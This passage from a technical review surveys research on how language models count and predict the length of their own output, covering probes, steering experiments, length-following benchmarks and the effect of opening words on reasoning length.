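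At each token of the summary, the researchers saved the outputs of the attention and MLP steps and trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict how many tokens the model had generated so far. The probe worked best on the output of the second layer's attention. In the main tests, on eight models with up to 70 billion parameters, its $R^2$ there was between 0.94 and 0.99 for every model and prompt except Phi-3.5-mini with Priming (0.73). Storing the models' weights at higher or lower precision made little difference.

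They then trained a separate probe on each of the 5,120 units in this output in Llama-2-13B-Chat. No single-unit probe did nearly as well as the probe on the full set. The best had an $R^2$ of 0.11 with the No-constraint prompt, 0.14 with Length and 0.38 with Priming. After the researchers trained the model further on the summarisation task, the best unit reached about 0.4 with all three prompts. The top three units were then the same for every prompt, and they were also the top three for Priming before this training.

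To test whether these units affect length, Moon and colleagues multiplied the units' values by a constant at every generated token. With Priming, positive factors made Llama-2-13B-Chat's summaries shorter and negative factors made them longer, even when the researchers changed only the best unit. In one example, the model summarized a 22-word sentence in 7 words without the change, in 6 words with the top ten units multiplied by 10, and in 19 words with them multiplied by −10. Scaling the units that the probe had ranked lowest had almost no effect. The top units were identified from summaries, but scaling them also changed the length of translations and story endings.

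Shorter summaries lost a little content. Human raters scored informativeness at 3.70 out of 5 for the original summaries and 3.63 for those produced with a factor of 10. In the model with further training, the score fell from 3.31 to 3.19. The researchers describe this as controlling length without losing informativeness, which is roughly right for moderate changes.

Scaling failed under several conditions:

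- With the No-constraint and Length prompts, positive factors did not shorten the summaries of Llama-2-13B-Chat before its further training.
- In models with grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design in which several heads share keys and values, scaling did not control length effectively until the researchers had trained them further on the task.
- Changing only the first generated token did not control length.
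- A factor of −10, which should lengthen the text, sometimes broke it. One summary became "S." and another "AssBlewUpNatGasPipEgy."

The comparison with the lowest-ranked units is also a weak control. If those units have small values to begin with, multiplying them by 10 disturbs the model much less.

### A count is not a target

The main objection to calling these "length representations" is that the probes predict how much the model has already written, so even a perfect score would not be evidence that the model represents the target length. At the tenth token, the correct prediction is the same for a 12-token summary and a 30-token one, although the first has 2 tokens left and the second has 20.

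The count may be little more than position. A token's absolute position isn't enough to tell how much of the summary precedes it, because the original sentences differ in length. But every prompt ends with the same words, "would be:". If an attention head spread its attention evenly over those words and every token after them, the share on those words would shrink with each new token, and a probe could convert this share into a count. Moon and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the probe did about as well when the prompt contained no target.

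If the units hold a count, scaling them up should make the model act as if it had already written more and stop sooner, which happened with Priming. It also makes some sense that scaling didn't shorten text with the other two prompts, because one gave no target and the other would require the model to count the tokens in the original sentence first. Under this interpretation, Llama-2-13B-Chat compares a count with a target when the prompt states one. However, the experiment changed only the count, so it doesn't show where the model keeps the target or how it compares the two. The countdown heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct provide better evidence for that step. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the stored target length, the predicted end of the text moved accordingly.

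### Training a model to count its own words

Models miss length targets mainly because they can't track how many words they have written, according to *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2025), a large benchmark of length instructions. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du et al., 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested this by teaching models to count.

Their method combines two kinds of training. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt with a target of $c$ words, and each answer of $L$ words earns the reward

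$$R = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|L-c|}{c}\right).$$

An 80-word answer to a request for 100 words earns a score of 0.8. The other kind of training reuses the same answers to teach counting. The researchers show the model its own text, ask how many words it contains, and train it to give the correct number. An answer that missed its target length still works as a counting example. The weight on counting is highest at the start of training and gradually falls to zero.

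The table shows the average deviation from the target length on LIFEBench, leaving out targets above 4,000 words.

| Model | Original | Reinforcement learning only | With counting added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.8% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 17.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.7% | 22.3% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1% | 19.7% | 12.7% |

Across three benchmarks of length instructions, the full method raised scores by an average of 20.92 points over the original models. Scores on general tests fell by an average of 1.45 points, but the drop was uneven. Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, fell from 82.5 to 74.5, although reinforcement learning alone caused a similar drop.

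Learning to count seems to help a model follow length instructions only once it has also learned to use the count. Training models only on the counting task barely changed their scores for obeying length instructions, which went from 40.9 to 40.7 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 46.0 to 46.8 in Qwen2.5-3B. After reinforcement learning, these models scored an average of 3.93 points higher than models that had not practised counting. Training on both tasks together added another 2.95 points.

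Part of the gain may instead have come from the counting task keeping the model exploring. With reinforcement learning alone, the model's answers soon became less varied and its progress levelled off, while adding the counting task kept the answers more varied. If that explanation is right, some unrelated extra task could have a similar effect.

Zhang, Du and colleagues also probed Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, before and after training. For 100 prompts with targets of 128 to 512 words, they used linear probes to predict the actual length of the answer from the model's state at the answer's first or last token. Predictions from the first token were nearly useless in the early layers and improved sharply around layer 10, while predictions from the last token were already good at layer 2. For both tokens, the correlation between predicted and actual length was highest in the fully trained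 model. The researchers interpret the first-token result as planning and the last-token result as awareness of what the model has written.

Both results have simpler explanations. Every prompt stated a target, so a probe at the first token could do well by reading the requested number, which attention may have copied there around layer 10. This would also explain why the probe did better after training. A model that follows the instruction more closely writes answers nearer the requested length, so the copied number predicts the actual length more accurately, even if the activations at that token haven't changed. At the last token, the position in the text reveals much of the answer's length. A stronger test would use many prompts with the same target and check whether the probe still predicts which answers will be longer.

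### Why exact counting is hard

Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied how well a transformer can count the occurrences of a token in a sequence in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*. If each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, an attention head can average the whole sequence, and the average contains each token's share. This requires at least as many dimensions as tokens in the vocabulary, because with fewer the directions overlap. Once the vocabulary is at least twice as large as the number of dimensions, this method must make errors on some sequences, and the errors grow at least in proportion to the square root of the sequence's length.

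This limit doesn't apply directly to the length of an answer. Every token adds the same amount to a token count, and to count words, the model only has to distinguish tokens that begin a word from tokens that continue one.

A second difficulty does apply. Because attention computes averages, an attention layer without information about position can't tell a text from two copies of it. A marker at the start of the answer can help, like the newline in Haiku's character count. If a head attends equally to the marker and to each word since, the marker's share after $w$ words is $1/(w+1)$, and the next word changes it by

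$$\frac{1}{w+1} - \frac{1}{w+2} = \frac{1}{(w+1)(w+2)}.$$

This is about 0.0076 after 10 words but only 0.0001 after 100. The MLP then has to turn the share back into a count. Yehudai and colleagues prove that, to do this exactly, an MLP with a single hidden layer of simple neurons needs a number of neurons that grows in proportion to the largest count. Counting is easier for Haiku because its count covers only one line.

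They also gave four open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters a list of tokens and asked how many times one of them occurred. Errors increased with the length of the list in all four, though more slowly in Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini, which were trained on more code, mathematics or logic. Gemma 2 still made mistakes when it wrote out the steps, losing its place in the list or adding tokens that were not there.

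*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can express very complex conditions on counts, including any combination of polynomial inequalities. The results above don't contradict this proof, because weights that solve a task can exist even if they have to be very large or training rarely finds them.

### Words, tokens and outside help

A model that counted tokens perfectly could still miss a target given in words, because the number of tokens per word varies. If text usually averages 1.3 tokens per word, a model aiming for 100 words could stop after 130 tokens, but an answer with many long names might average 1.5 and contain only 87 words. The unit also matters when testing models. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes a version of LIFEBench that keeps the same tasks and target numbers but measures length in tokens. Its scores are not directly comparable with the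 original ones, and the same target can mean different amounts of text for different models because each has its own tokenizer.

Some methods avoid using the internal count. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) proposes a prompt that makes the model write countdown markers into its text. The model can then read the previous marker and subtract, instead of recovering the count from everything it has written. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026), an external counter gives the model the length at the end of each sentence, and further training teaches models to use this information. As in LenEmb (2016), a program does the counting. The counter interrupts generation, which can slow a system that serves many users at once.

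### How accurately models obey

LIFEBench contains 10,800 instructions in English and Chinese with targets from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese). If $D$ is the deviation as a fraction of the target, an answer that should have exactly the requested length scores

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 100\,e^{5D} & \text{if } D < 0, \\ 100\,e^{-2D} & \text{if } D \ge 0. \end{cases}$$

With a target of 100 words, an 80-word answer scores 37 and a 120-word answer scores 67. The scores in *LARFT* are not comparable with these because they match the formula $100\,e^{-2|D|}$ applied to the average deviation, with no extra penalty for answers that are too short.

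Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested 26 models in 2025, and only three scored 60 or more on exact lengths: OpenAI's o3-mini (75.4), Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning (61.3) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.0). Most models followed short targets reasonably well but did much worse beyond a certain length. The researchers suggest that reasoning models can adjust the length in their intermediate steps, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored lower than DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first. When the instruction set only an upper limit, 19 models scored above 90. This task is much easier because a model can stay under the limit by writing very little, without counting accurately.

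More recent results cover only very short answers. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested 13 models in June 2026 on 100 simple questions with targets of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The main results exclude two Gemini models whose saved answers were suspiciously short, possibly because of how they were collected. With the instruction "Answer using exactly N words", the other 11 models hit the target 49.5% of the time and missed by an average of 0.71 words. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 82.3%. GPT-5.5, with its reasoning turned off, reached 62.7%, and Mistral Small only 24.7%. When six of the models were given a range of 8 to 12 words instead of an exact number, their answers fell within it 89.4% of the time. Models therefore usually get close to the requested length in short answers but often miss the exact number by a word.

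The wording of the instruction mattered almost as much as the choice of model. The instruction "Avoid using any number of words other than N" lowered accuracy across the 11 models to 28.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 54.7% to 4.7%. In a test with nine models, the positively worded "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" also reduced accuracy, from 54.9% to 36.7%.

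All five annotators agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words, yet the models did 12.2 percentage points worse with it than with the plain instruction. The questions, targets and counting method were the same in both cases, so poor counting alone can't explain these errors. Some of them probably arise earlier, when the model has to turn the instruction into a target it can use.

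## Estimating how much text remains

Most prompts don't set a length. A model usually names the capital of France in one sentence, but it may write several hundred words to explain the causes of the First World War. It only has to choose the next token each time, so it could write either answer without estimating the final length, by checking at each step whether the answer is complete.

Probes suggest that models' internal states contain information about the length of an answer even before its first token. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, argue that these states must encode the eventual length if a model can decide when to stop. This doesn't follow for the early part of an answer, because a model that only checks for completeness doesn't need to distinguish an answer of 50 tokens from one of 500 at the tenth token.

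A length probe can succeed for several reasons. The model's internal state may only support a forecast, because it encodes the type of question and the probe has learned how long answers to such questions tend to be. The state may instead contain an estimate that the model updates as it writes. Or it may contain a plan, meaning a value that helps determine whether the model continues. To establish a plan, researchers would have to show that whether the model stops normally depends on that value.

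### Forecasts from the prompt

A service that answers many users at once can reduce the average wait by handling short answers first, but to do this it has to predict which answers will be short. Many earlier systems used a separate small model to guess the length from the prompt. Xie and colleagues instead used the language model's own states at the prompt tokens, giving more weight to tokens where the next token was hard to predict. On their test set, the average error was 29% lower than with the best earlier method.

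One of their results shows how accurate a forecast can be without access to any plan. They predicted the lengths of answers by GPT-4 and Claude 2, with average errors of 87 and 68 tokens. Outsiders can't read those models' internal states, so the predictions must have relied on another model's states, which can't contain either model's plan.

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes with one hidden layer to predict the length of a model's answer from its internal states before the first token of the answer. They used four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The predicted lengths correlated strongly with the actual ones in the versions trained to follow instructions and more weakly in the base versions. The probes also worked on prompts from a different dataset, but less accurately. When asked to estimate the length of their answers in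 tokens, the instruction-following versions did much worse than the probes, and the base versions gave estimates almost unrelated to the actual lengths.

Dong and colleagues take this gap as a sign that models encode more about their answers than they can report. But the comparison favours the probes, which learned from many answers of known length, while the models had at most a few examples. The researchers also leave open whether the encoded information influences the answer.

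Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, use simpler probes and stricter baselines. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B, all in versions trained to follow instructions, and trained two linear probes for each. If an answer has $T$ tokens in total, $r_t = T - t$ of them remain after token $t$. The probes predict these two quantities:

$$\hat{T} = w^\top h_{\text{prompt}} + b, \qquad \hat{r}_t = v^\top h_t + c.$$

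Here $h_{\text{prompt}}$ is the state at the last prompt token and $h_t$ is the state at token $t$ of the answer, both concatenated across all layers. The completion-length probe therefore makes one prediction before the answer starts, and the remaining-count probe makes a new one at every token.

The researchers used seven datasets. Five contain ordinary questions: GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions), OpenThoughts (longer reasoning problems) and TriviaQA (short factual questions). In the other two, the model counts up from 0 to a given number or down from that number to 0. The researchers tested every model on every dataset, except Mistral on TriviaQA.

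Raw errors are hard to interpret, because lengths are easy to predict in a dataset whose answers have similar lengths. Merzouk and colleagues therefore compared the completion-length probe with a baseline that always predicts the dataset's median length. On the five sets of ordinary questions, the probe's error was 0.57 to 0.88 times the baseline's. On the counting tasks it was 0.04 to 0.51 times the baseline's, but those prompts practically state the length of the answer. So did the prompts for the first-token probe that Zhang and colleagues used in *LARFT*.

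A probe might do no more than pick up on words that tend to appear in questions with long answers. To check this for Llama on GSM8K, the researchers trained a simple model on the prompt's length and vocabulary, without access to internal states:

| Predictor | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Median length | 58.7 |
| Prompt wording | 50.5 |
| Completion-length probe | 42.3 |

The wording alone accounts for half of the probe's improvement over the median. The rest could come from anything the wording model misses, such as how many steps a problem requires. Predicting length from that would still be a forecast, and a better text classifier might do it without using Llama's internals.

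The software picked tokens partly at random, so Llama's answers to the same question varied in length and no prediction from the prompt could be exact. The researchers generated ten new answers to each question and compared each answer's length with the median of the other nine. The average difference was 34.8 tokens, so an error of 42.3 tokens is fairly close to the best achievable.

### Updating the estimate during the answer

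*Don't Stop Me Now* (Shahout, Malach and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheduling system called TRAIL that updates its prediction of the remaining output length after every token. A small nonlinear probe reads a middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and sorts the remaining length into ten ranges between 0 and 512 tokens. The system combines each new prediction with the previous ones, which makes the estimate less erratic. Layers 10 to 15 gave the most accurate predictions. The average error was 2.66 times lower than that of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, which predicted the length from the prompt alone.

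Piotrowski, Bystroński and colleagues (2025), in *When Will the Tokens End?*, predicted the exact number of remaining tokens in the same Llama model. Their best method treated the states at different layers as connected points in a graph. It more than halved the error relative to length for short answers.

These systems show that length can be predicted from hidden states, but it's less clear how much the model itself updates its estimate as it writes. BERT's prediction used only the prompt, while TRAIL's probe could also use everything the model had written so far. Xie and colleagues offer a closer comparison, using sets of answers that a model produced to the same prompt during reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B, updating the prediction during the answer lowered the average error from 95 to 81 tokens. Since the answers in each set share a prompt, the improvement must come from the text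 of the answer. Some of the improvement is trivial, however, because an answer that already has 200 tokens can't turn out to have 100.

To account for this, Merzouk and colleagues used a countdown that starts with the completion-length probe's prediction and subtracts one for every token written. If the model's states contained nothing new about length after the prompt, the remaining-count probe should have little advantage over the countdown. The table gives each method's error as a fraction of the median baseline's error.

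| Dataset | Llama: countdown | Llama: probe | Olmo: countdown | Olmo: probe | Mistral: countdown | Mistral: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| MATH | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| OpenThoughts | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.77 | not run | not run |

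The probe did better than the countdown in 10 of the 14 cases and was slightly behind in the other four. This is reasonable evidence that the states contain information about length that was not available at the end of the prompt. But the countdown is a weak baseline once an answer runs past its predicted end, because it never corrects the original prediction. A baseline that predicted the typical remaining length at each position would be harder to beat.

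In another control, the researchers trained a probe on remaining lengths shuffled within each answer. This probe could learn whether an answer was long or short, but not how far along it was. Its average error was 67.6 tokens, compared with 34.5 for the normal probe and 70.2 for the median. Most of the normal probe's advantage in this test therefore came from information about position within the answer. A running count of the tokens written, like the one Moon and colleagues found in summaries, would provide part of that information.

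The length signal was weak in the early layers. In Qwen3-4B, the probes' error fell mainly through the middle third of the network and levelled off in the upper third. A probe on the starting vectors did badly, so the current token alone isn't enough to estimate how much text is left.

### One direction or several

If models represented remaining length the same way for every task, a probe trained on one dataset should work on others. Merzouk and colleagues found that whether probes transferred depended on their training data. Probes trained on the counting tasks did not beat the median baseline on ordinary questions in any of 22 combinations of model and dataset. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat it on the counting tasks in 10 of 18 combinations.

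The researchers suggest that this transfer is one-way because one number in the prompt determines the length in a counting task, so a probe can rely on any direction that reflects that number, even if that direction has nothing to do with length elsewhere. Ordinary questions vary more, so a probe trained on them has to find something more general.

The general direction is still far from universal. In Llama, a probe trained on OpenThoughts worked on both counting tasks and on MMLU-Pro, but its error on GSM8K was 1.54 times the baseline's. A probe trained on GSM8K failed on both counting tasks. So part of what each probe learned must be specific to its training dataset, as one would expect if it was predicting the remaining length from the type of question.

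### The jump at "Wait"

Models that reason in writing sometimes reach an answer, identify a mistake and start again, often with the word "Wait". If a model keeps updating an estimate of how much text remains, the estimate should rise at that point. Merzouk and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and found 55 such cases. The predicted remaining length rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at "Wait", whereas it fell by 0.7 at comparable positions in other answers. Of the 7,938 different tokens in the answers, "Wait" produced the largest average rise.

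In one example, the model had just written in bold that someone was 25 years old, and the estimate had dropped as low as 6 tokens. When the model then wrote "Wait" and began to question the result, the estimate rose from 71 to 277 tokens, although 802 were left. The bold answer had apparently led the probe to predict that the text was about to end, and the later rise only partly corrected the error.

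The word "Wait" itself could also cause the jump. In the probe's training data, a lot of text usually followed this word, so the probe could have learned to add about 70 tokens whenever it appeared. The comparison positions did not contain the word, so the test can't distinguish this from a rise that occurs because the model now has more work to do. A further test could compare cases where "Wait" leads to a long correction with cases where the model confirms its answer and stops. If the jump was larger in the first group from the start, the word alone couldn't explain the difference.

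### Length without the words

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) provides evidence that models do not estimate the length of ordinary text by choosing the words in advance. Ma and Rui had Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models continue passages from a large text collection, then trained linear probes to predict which token the model would write a given number of steps later. The probes' accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than a baseline that used only how often each token occurs.

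By contrast, the length probes gave useful information about the end of an answer when it was still hundreds of tokens away. The two results are compatible because a rough length is much simpler to predict than a particular word. Ma and Rui's probes also had a harder task, choosing among all the tokens in the vocabulary after training on only 1,000 passages, so they may have missed some information about later words.

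DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model released in 2026, makes the separation between length and wording visible. It doesn't write from left to right. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises all of them together over a number of steps, filling the unused end of the block with padding tokens. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, used the padding to read off the expected length. If $p_i$ is the probability that position $i$ contains padding, then

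$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_i (1-p_i),$$

because each position adds the probability that it contains real text. For the prompt "Explain how photosynthesis works, in 2 sentences", the model was almost certain after one step that every position beyond 55 would be padding. It had not yet settled on most of the words. The finished answer had 50 tokens. When the researchers changed the number of sentences in the prompt, the estimate after one step stayed close to the final length, and two steps later it was almost perfect.

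These prompts specified how many sentences to write, so they don't show that DiffusionGemma estimates length equally well without such an instruction. The result is also hard to apply to ordinary language models, which write one token at a time and whose training doesn't directly reward an early guess about length. DiffusionGemma's training does, because the model has to predict every position in the block, including the padding.

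### Steering by remaining length

The evidence so far shows that length can be read from the model's activations. To test whether this information can affect the output, Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K. They took the part of the remaining-count probe that reads a given layer, scaled it to unit norm, and added a multiple $\alpha$ of it to the residual stream at every position. A positive $\alpha$ should make the model behave as if more text remained, and a negative $\alpha$ as if less remained. The table shows the average answer length in tokens.

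| Layer | α = −8 | α = −4 | α = 0 | α = 4 | α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22 | 145 | 232 | 202 | 862 |
| 16 | 58 | 166 | 230 | 798 | 1,023 |
| 24 | 155 | 213 | 227 | 240 | 283 |

Steering at layer 24 changed answer length in the intended direction at every step, from 155 tokens to 283, compared with 227 without steering. The original model assigned the steered text a somewhat lower probability than its own, and at most 2.1% of answers reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. At layer 8, a small positive push made answers shorter instead of longer. At layer 16, the same push made two thirds of the answers reach the limit.

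The orderly result at layer 24 is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because the layer and range were chosen after all the results were seen. The study tested only one model and one dataset, and it did not measure whether the steered answers were still correct. Most importantly, it did not test steering with random directions of the same size, so the effect may not be specific to this direction.

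Even a specific effect would not prove that Llama plans the length of its answers. A probe that predicts remaining length will use signs that an answer is about to end, such as a concluding sentence. Pushing the state along the probe's direction could therefore make the end-of-sequence token more or less likely without changing any estimate of the remaining length. Dräger's copying experiment was a stricter test because the small networks had to stop at exactly the new step. An equivalent test in Llama would transplant the value for 20 remaining tokens into a state with 200 left and check whether the answer ended about 20 tokens later.

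Merzouk and colleagues state this limit and avoid the word "plan" for their results. Their findings also apply only to answers that ended on their own, because the remaining length of an unfinished answer is unknown. For Llama, this restriction excluded less than 0.5% of the answers on GSM8K, but about 15% on MATH and more than 30% on OpenThoughts. The probes' accuracy on long reasoning was therefore measured only on the shorter cases.

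### Difficulty and the length of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they tend to write more for harder problems. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues argue in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) that these models set the amount of reasoning in advance. They studied open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the MATH problems, which are rated 1 to 5 for difficulty. They used a linear probe to predict the length of the reasoning from the model's internal state just before the reasoning started. The predictions had a correlation with the actual length above 0.8 across a range of models, and 0.84 in their main example.

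They then subtracted the average state for the easiest problems from the average for each harder level. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction and got longer with difficulty. Adding their average to the model's state generally made the reasoning longer, and subtracting it made the reasoning shorter and usually less accurate. The length of the final answer did not change. The average vector worked at least partly by changing the score of the token that ends the reasoning.

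Adding the vector gives better evidence of an effect on the output than a probe alone, but the vector comes from differences in problem difficulty. Adding it may make the model treat an easy problem as a hard one and reason for longer, even if the model stores no planned length. Difficulty could also explain the high correlation, since hard problems need more steps. Both results fit a length forecast based on difficulty at least as well as they fit a plan.

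Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026) found in *Jumping the Line* that changes to a prompt lowered a probe's estimate of the answer's length far more than the actual length.

Ma and Rui's work on rhyme shows why readable information about future text may not be a plan. They gave models the first line of a couplet. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the model's state at the newline ending that line. When they replaced this state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched, although their states also contained the information. Those two models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, so they did not need a plan at the newline.

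### How the first word affects length

Models may control length in a similar way, by attending to an earlier word. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. These models nearly always start their reasoning with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Reasoning that starts with "Okay" or "Alright" is usually much longer, even when the researchers chose the first word themselves and kept the questions the same.

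One explanation is that the first word leads to different sentences, which take more or fewer tokens. To test this, the researchers took reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright", replaced only that word, kept the next 199 tokens unchanged, and had the model continue. The table shows how many further tokens of reasoning it wrote on GSM8K.

| Model | First word unchanged | Replaced with "To" | Replaced with "First" |
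|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 419 | 525 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 483 | 347 |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 1,348 | 683 | 666 |

Replacing one word associated with long reasoning, 200 tokens back, with one associated with short reasoning cut the remaining reasoning by half or more. Accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points, so the edit did not simply confuse the models. The reverse replacement lengthened the remaining reasoning. The reduction was smaller in other tasks, and was only 5 to 13% in a set of programming problems.

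Liu and colleagues then looked for the positions where the first word still affected the models' predictions. They compared next-token probabilities when the first word was "First" and when it was "Okay", with the rest of the text identical. A tenth of the positions accounted for 69 to 82% of the total difference. At these positions, the models also tended to attend more to the first word.

Blocking attention to the first word at the most sensitive positions reduced the difference in length between reasoning that opened with "First" and reasoning that opened with "Okay" by 51 to 96%. Blocking it at every third position had a smaller effect, even though this changed more of the text. When the researchers kept "First" as the opening word but used the probabilities for an "Okay" opening at the sensitive positions, the reasoning became 3.7 to 7.9 times longer. The length effect therefore seems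 to depend on a limited number of choices, such as whether to check a result again, though the researchers did not establish what each choice contributes.

This makes it less likely that these models form a fixed plan from the question. The same question can lead to reasoning of very different lengths depending on the first word of the reasoning, so a probe that reads only the question can at best predict an average over the likely openings. The model could still have a length estimate that it updates to account for the first word, but it would not need one to produce this effect, because it can look back at "Okay" whenever it chooses between continuing and concluding. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned during training to associate certain openings with longer texts.

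All three models learned from DeepSeek-R1, so they may share an association that other models lack. The experiments measured only the text and the attention to the first word, not an internal estimate of length. Applying a remaining-count probe to the edited reasoning would connect the two lines of work. At the 200th token, the two versions differ in only one much earlier word, but very different amounts of text remain. If the probe gave the same estimate for both, the model would have to control length by some other means.
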